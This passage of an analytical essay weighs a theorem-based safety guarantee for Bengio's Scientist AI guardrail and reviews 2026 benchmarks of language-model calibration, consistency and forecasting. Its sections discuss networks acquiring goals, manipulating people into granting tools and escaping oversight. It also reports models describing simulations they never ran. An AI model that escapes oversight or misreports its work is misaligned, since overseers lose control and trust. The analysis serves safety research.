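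Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about combining safety techniques. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 10% will all fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but with probability 10% if they always fail in the same circumstances. The 10,000 judgements in the chatbot example are probably closer to the second case, because they all come from the same network, and a network that generalises well from one conversation to the next will also generalise its mistakes.

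Bengio and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors are correlated. This defends the theorem well, but it leaves R_shell without a value, so the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ gives no reason to think that R_shell is small.

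Untrained networks, whose weights are random, may share an even simpler error of answering close to 50% to every question. Their estimates of harm with and without a reply then barely differ, so a guardrail that limits only the increase in risk accepts every reply. The paper suggests that starting near 50% is an advantage because it makes very low estimates of harm unlikely. That helps a guardrail that blocks a reply whenever the estimate itself is high, but not one that compares two estimates.

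If the chatbot is harmful without a working guardrail, most untrained Predictors in this example would count as dangerous, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the main theorem would guarantee nothing. The version that treats bands separately could still give a useful bound, because training moves the Predictor out of the band of untrained networks. A developer could also add a limit on the estimated harm itself.

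### The argument from many dimensions

The paper's appendix gives a geometric argument that R_shell is small. It uses a space with one dimension for each question the Predictor can answer and the posterior at the centre. A Predictor's errors form an arrow from the centre. In the simplest case, a loss band contains all arrows of one length, spread evenly across all directions.

Let d be the number of dimensions and m the number that matter for the harm. The m relevant dimensions account for an average share of m/d of an arrow's squared length. A Predictor is dangerous only if their share is at least some larger value v. Bengio and colleagues show that

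> P(share ≥ v) ≤ exp(−(d ÷ 2) × D(v ‖ m/d)),

where D is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no events with probabilities v and m/d.

In a space with very many dimensions, random errors hardly ever concentrate on the few questions that matter. If 10,000 of a million questions matter, their average share of the error is 1%. The probability that their share is 2% or more is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰, and the probability that it is at least half is at most about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

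Real networks don't spread their errors evenly, so the full bound has three corrections:

> dangerous fraction in a band ≤ exp(patterns + start + training − sparsity).

"Sparsity" is the exponent from the simple case, about 1,957 for the 2% share. "Patterns" is the logarithm of the number of ways errors could combine to cause the harm. "Start" measures how much more common dangerous Predictors are among networks with random weights than among evenly spread arrows. "Training" measures how far features that affect training, such as gradient size, happen to distinguish dangerous Predictors from others.

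Bengio and colleagues expect the first and third corrections to grow with m, while sparsity grows with the much larger d. This argument works if the harm requires a large share of the total error. For a share of one half, sparsity is about 807,000, or 81 per relevant question. For a share of 2%, sparsity is about 0.2 per relevant question, and corrections of that size would cancel it. The argument is therefore strongest for Predictors that are accurate about almost everything except the harm.

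The "start" correction also has to account for the chatbot's blind spot. If 1% of the networks in a band share that blind spot, the band's dangerous fraction is at least 0.01, even if the geometry of evenly spread arrows implies a smaller one. With a sparsity of 1,957 and only one harmful pattern, "start" would have to be at least 1,952, which cancels nearly all of the advantage.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity can fail if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where large changes in the answers barely change the loss. Errors about rare harms may well lie there, since they barely affect a loss like Richardson's. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give at least a fixed share of its weight to questions about safety. Such errors then count more often, but each one may still add very little to the loss. Nobody can check how flat these directions are until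 there is a formula for J.

### A test that can only refute

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would independently train many randomly initialised networks and sort the resulting Predictors into narrow loss bands. Red teams would then search each band for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the claim.

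Finding no dangerous Predictors in a sample would not confirm that they are rare. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous, researchers would have to draw three million at random from the same band and find them all harmless. Networks with random weights almost never have a low loss, so researchers can't just draw initial Predictors from the bands that matter most. The paper suggests borrowing methods that statistical physicists use to estimate how common rare states are, but says that empirical probes alone cannot certify that R_shell is small.

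A second test concerns C_bad. Researchers would check whether gradients, curvature or other quantities that affect training can predict which Predictors within one loss band belong to some stand-in for the dangerous set. If they can, training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

Both tests need to recognise a dangerous Predictor, which requires the exact posterior, so a toy problem like the exploding bandit would be a natural place to start. A test there could show whether errors tend to be shared, but its numbers might not apply to a large network.

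### Goals that arise inside the network

The published objections mostly address the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI rather than the theorem. One objection is that a network may acquire goals that no reward specified. Dung and Mai suggest that agency might emerge naturally, "perhaps even almost inevitably", in sufficiently capable systems. They add that a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools even if it began without agency. Still, of the seven approaches they compare, they count Scientist AI among the two with the fewest weaknesses, partly because deception arguably requires agency. That advantage would disappear if agency emerged anyway.

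Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the predictor is safe at both ends of training. A network with random weights has no coherent goals, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices that are unlikely to arise by chance. The exact posterior, at the other end, has no goals either. The danger lies between these points, where the 2026 paper relies on the Explainer's readable statements and on the theorem, which counts harmful patterns of answers regardless of their cause.

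A goal, however, can coordinate many errors while taking few bits to specify. A network might contain a rule to give low estimates whenever a question concerns its own oversight. If that rule took 100 bits to specify and random networks behaved like random programs, about one in 10³⁰ would follow it. That fraction is far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and it is the same whether the rule produces 100 errors or 10,000. Real networks aren't random programs, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

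Training might also make such rules more common without rewarding them. A Predictor has to model people and AI agents who plan, and the mechanism it uses to predict their plans could become part of one that makes plans. The "training" correction would have to cover this kind of accident.

Symmetry gives little protection when the harm event is escape from oversight. Consequence-invariant training may be equally likely to produce any of several mirror-image goals, which makes each one less likely. But as Bengio notes in his post on AI agents, staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal. Many different goals therefore lead to escape, and their probabilities add up. The case for a small R_shell then depends on goals of any kind being rare.

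### Learning causes without acting

Another objection is that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that A and B can be correlated because A causes B, B causes A, both share a cause, or because of how the data was selected. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right without causal assumptions or experiments. The post concludes that reinforcement learning, which Scientist AI avoids, is also what lets AI systems learn new causal models.

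One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. The author answered that time order doesn't help much, and that a system relying on human descriptions would be an index of existing knowledge rather than a scientist.

A better reply, in the 2026 paper, is that the data can include other people's experiments. If the hospital's engineers have run a command on test servers, the Predictor can learn from the results without running it. Ordinary software around the Predictor may also search databases or run simulations and pass it the results. This doesn't help if nobody has done the experiment. The posterior should then remain uncertain about the cause, and a cautious guardrail would block the action.

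The theorem measures danger using the posterior, so it holds even if the Predictor's causal knowledge is poor. But if the posterior represents a cause as a coincidence, a harmful Predictor could count as safe.

The same post argues that avoiding action would leave Scientist AI behind competitors whose systems explore. Bengio and colleagues respond that the software around the Predictor can do the exploring, under rules that people can audit. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that this makes safety depend on governance, since no theorem about training can stop someone from adding software that pursues goals. Bengio and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work. They also warn that training the Predictor itself on the results of its own actions would bring back the selection pressure the design is meant to exclude.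 A company that did so to catch up with competitors could no longer rely on this safety argument.

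## How calibrated and consistent current language models are

LawZero has not yet published measurements of a trained Predictor, so the evidence on how well machines estimate probabilities comes from ordinary language models. A hospital that wanted a guardrail today would also have to build it from one of these models. Researchers tested many of them in 2026, and how well they did depended heavily on the kind of question.

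### Direct and stepwise answers

In the earlier script example, a model put the risk at 0.4% when the engineers asked directly and at 1.6% when they asked in steps. Potash looked for such conflicts in seven current models in October 2026. One test item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The model reads reports from three sources, along with each source's track record. In separate conversations, it then estimates how likely the plant is to close, how likely one source (a newspaper) is to be careful, and how likely the plant is to close if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers are 30.7%, 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, which satisfy the law of total probability:

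> 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash measures inconsistency as the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the total that the stepwise answers imply. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap between the conflicting answers about the script is about 1.4.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that survives rewording | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
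|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The two most consistent models gave answers that differed from their own stepwise totals by less than 2 percentage points on average, although nobody had trained them for this test. These two models also reasoned the least. Within each model, the wording that led to more reasoning didn't make the answers more consistent.

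Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from contradictory ones. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varies around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's gap but leave most of Gemini's. The gap left after averaging is a root mean square, so a few large conflicts can push it above the average gap, as they do for DeepSeek. These remaining gaps also differ from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them.

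All seven models did well when the prompt stated every probability and the problem was a simple calculation. They did worst when the evidence was verbal, such as "most sources are careful", and the claim combined several smaller ones. On those problems, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A question about a hospital's servers would probably be more like these problems than the simple calculations.

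A guardrail needs the probability of harm if an action runs, regardless of who decides to run it. This can differ from the rate of harm in cases where people chose the action. The models nearly always distinguished the two, but DeepSeek and GLM each failed to do so once, on the same item about battery charging. DeepSeek answered 67%, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The correct answer was 60.5%, the probability of success for a battery charged slowly regardless of its origin.

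Inconsistency was a useful sign of error. In every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average two to five times as far from the truth as those with a gap of at most 0.1, so a developer can flag doubtful answers before the outcomes are known. Which answer was more reliable depended on the model. When the gap was above 0.5, the stepwise total was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

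Most of the error remains even where the inconsistency is small. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers agree with each other to within 0.08 but miss the truth by 0.34. Part of this error comes from the puzzles, since a model has to guess what number the author meant by "usually", but a guardrail would have to interpret words like that too.

As Potash recounts, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 to evaluate models on questions whose answers nobody knows. Paleka and colleagues later applied them to forecasting models, measuring inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from contradictory forecasts. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found that language models violated even simple rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. All seven models Potash tested now come within about two percentage points of satisfying such rules on typical checks.

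In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) got a less favourable result with forecasts of real events. They tried to build Dutch books against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B in 30 scenarios, each of which tested one rule of probability. When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one scenario. These models are older than most of Potash's. Even a tiny violation allows a Dutch book, so a high violation rate doesn't imply large errors.

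Asking a model all the questions in one conversation can make a guardrail look more reliable than it is, because the model can make its later answers consistent with its first even if the first was wrong. A hospital that uses contradictions as a warning should therefore ask each question in a separate conversation.

### Updating on evidence

A guardrail also has to revise its estimates as new log entries arrive. Filbry and colleagues tested this in an invented branch of protein science, so the models couldn't rely on memory. Each of five made-up worlds has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class and everything else Bayes' rule requires. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result, updates its probabilities and repeats this up to six times.

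When five open-weight models had to answer without reasoning first, the probability they gave the true class by the end was on average at least 30 percentage points below the exact Bayesian posterior. Three of the models also have a reasoning mode, and with it they came close to the exact posterior. Their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer. The models correctly identified the need for a simulation, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian.

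So current models can do the calculation, at least with the right tools. But the prompt supplied the prior and the likelihoods, which are the hard part for a hospital. In a second test, a game of 20 questions about animals, the models had to supply their own likelihoods. The best model, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, stayed mostly consistent with its own numbers for about ten questions, though the test did not measure whether those numbers were right.

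Training can also improve updating. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024. The model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are unknown. After each of five rounds, it is told which flight the user wanted. One version was the original model, one was trained on users' true choices, and one was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian, including the wrong ones. The version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations made the same choice as the exact Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model did little better than chance (33%).

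A model can learn more from the Bayesian's wrong recommendations than from the user's true choices, probably because the evidence in early rounds doesn't settle what the user wants. The true choice then looks partly random to the model, whereas the Bayesian's recommendation is the one the evidence supports.

After this training, the model still disagreed with the Bayesian on 16% of choices, though it then usually leaned towards the Bayesian's second choice rather than its last. It was also more decisive than the evidence justified. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activations and found that the Bayesian-trained model chose about as well as its beliefs allowed, so better choices would require better beliefs. The version trained on true choices encoded more about the user than its recommendations reflected, which is a small, measurable case of the problem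 of eliciting latent knowledge.

An exact Bayesian could act as the teacher here because there are at most 625 possible sets of preferences, but nobody can compute such a teacher's answers for the hospital's servers.

### Confidence in answers and in finished work

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

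Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is as bad as claiming certainty every time and being wrong on 37% of the questions. The Brier score also depends on knowledge, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The best models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, which is safer than being overconfident.

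Judging an agent's work is closer to what a guardrail does. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished code and estimate the chance that it was correct. The reviewers could read the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
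|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but it lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence in good and bad code about equally. Rescaling that model's ordinary estimates with a simple statistical method worked much better, cutting the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

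Rescaling corrects the overall level of a model's probabilities but does not improve their ranking. Given one correct and one faulty piece of code, GPT-5.2 Codex rated the correct one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After rescaling, the model resembles forecaster A, which is calibrated but uninformative.

Confidence estimates made during the work predicted success no better. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks the model went on to solve.

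Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so a hospital might not be able to rely on them to catch one another's errors. When asked before the work began whether a task would succeed, all three models gave the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When Kaddour and colleagues used the bug-hunting prompt on finished code, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

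The study dates from February 2026. Newer models probably solve more of these tasks, which would narrow the gap even if their confidence stayed the same.

### Forecasting real events

AI systems look much better at forecasting news and statistics. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

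The forecasting platform Metaculus runs live contests between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The bots' average score against the professionals, where zero means equal, rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer, so the difference between the bots and the professionals was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

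Some of the skill may come from the questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on many questions. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that questions such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup are unlike the novel risks that decision-makers ask about. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells human forecasts, but the objection applies to the hospital, where no market publishes a price for the risk of a server command.

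These contests also reward overall accuracy, which can hide poor calibration. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate.

More capable models can make worse forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 models to forecast ranges of outcomes instead of single probabilities. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them, more capable models made worse forecasts (a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy). When growth was linear before the same kind of interruption, more capable models did better (+0.61). More capable models also made worse forecasts on real data about COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

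The stronger models were better at spotting exponential growth and extended it further. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of late-1980s Brazilian prices mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

The cause of this error is worrying for a guardrail, which has to allow for events that don't follow the pattern in its logs, even if overestimating an epidemic is the safer mistake. Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, the usual way of scoring forecasts, would also not have revealed the problem. In the strategy game where Merrill and colleagues first found it, more capable models scored better on these questions but made worse long-range forecasts of quantities.

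### Why models are overconfident

Language models are first trained to predict the next word of a text, with errors penalised by the log score, which is a proper score. If a third of the texts that begin "The archive is" continue with "intact", the best prediction for that word is one third. But this is how often the word follows the phrase, not the probability that a particular archive is intact, which a safety guarantee would need.

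*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that states its confidence in words "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". This can't fully explain models' stated confidence, because the best models on ConfidenceBench gave fairly sensible probabilities.

Later training can make matters worse. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one and gets nothing for "I don't know". If its chance of being right is p, then

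> expected points from answering = p − k × (1 − p).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who train for high scores encourage confident guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If errors carry no penalty, answering raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 1% chance of being right. With a nine-point penalty for errors, that chance must be above 90%. A reward based on a proper score for the model's stated probability would remove the incentive to guess confidently.

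Training for human approval may have a similar effect, since people can mistake confidence for competence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that such training distorts a model's internal probabilities. Merrill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On series that grew and then broke, this training increased the forecast error at least tenfold in 41% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The comparison covers all of this training together, so it can't show which part increased the error.

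Calibration also weakens on unfamiliar inputs. A developer can rescale a model's probabilities using past outcomes, as Kaddour and colleagues did, but the correction is based on the tasks those outcomes came from. It may be wrong for a new backup tool, where the hospital most needs a reliable estimate.

### Measured errors and the hospital's limit

GPT-6.1 Sol's average inconsistency was 1.5 percentage points, which is 1.5 million times the hospital's limit of 10⁻⁸. The comparison is somewhat unfair because errors normally shrink as probabilities do. In log-odds, the model's average error against the truth was 0.34, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4. If errors in log-odds were also about that size for rare harms, the hospital could allow for a typical error by making its limit slightly stricter.

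No benchmark shows that calibration holds at very small probabilities. Potash used only questions whose true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, and treated any answer below 1% as 1%. Filbry and colleagues raised every probability below one in a million to that level. ConfidenceBench and Metaculus's own bots use a scale from 0 to 100. The number of questions also limits what a benchmark can show. By the rule of three, even a flawless record on 200 independent questions shows only that the error rate is below about 1.5%.

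Errors about rare events also barely change the usual scores, as the example of forecaster C showed. Weather forecasters have far more data, but their forecasts can still be well calibrated overall and poorly calibrated for extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) therefore checks extremes separately, by comparing how many occurred with how many the forecasts implied. A hospital could do the same for moderately rare events such as failed backups, though not for serious harms.

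There is good evidence for optimism about more common events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that models' best Brier scores improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year. It extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, and the institute announced likely parity in July 2026. The gains in Bayesian updating from reasoning, code and targeted training are further evidence for this optimism. If progress continues, a guardrail may soon give trustworthy estimates for risks of a few percent, at least in familiar situations.

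Better models might also help estimate the probability of rare harms without having to judge a probability of 10⁻⁸ directly. A model could write a program, as Gemini did with the proteins, that calculates the risk from events common enough to measure, such as the loss of a single copy of the records. Engineers could then check each number and assumption in the program, including any assumption that the losses are independent.
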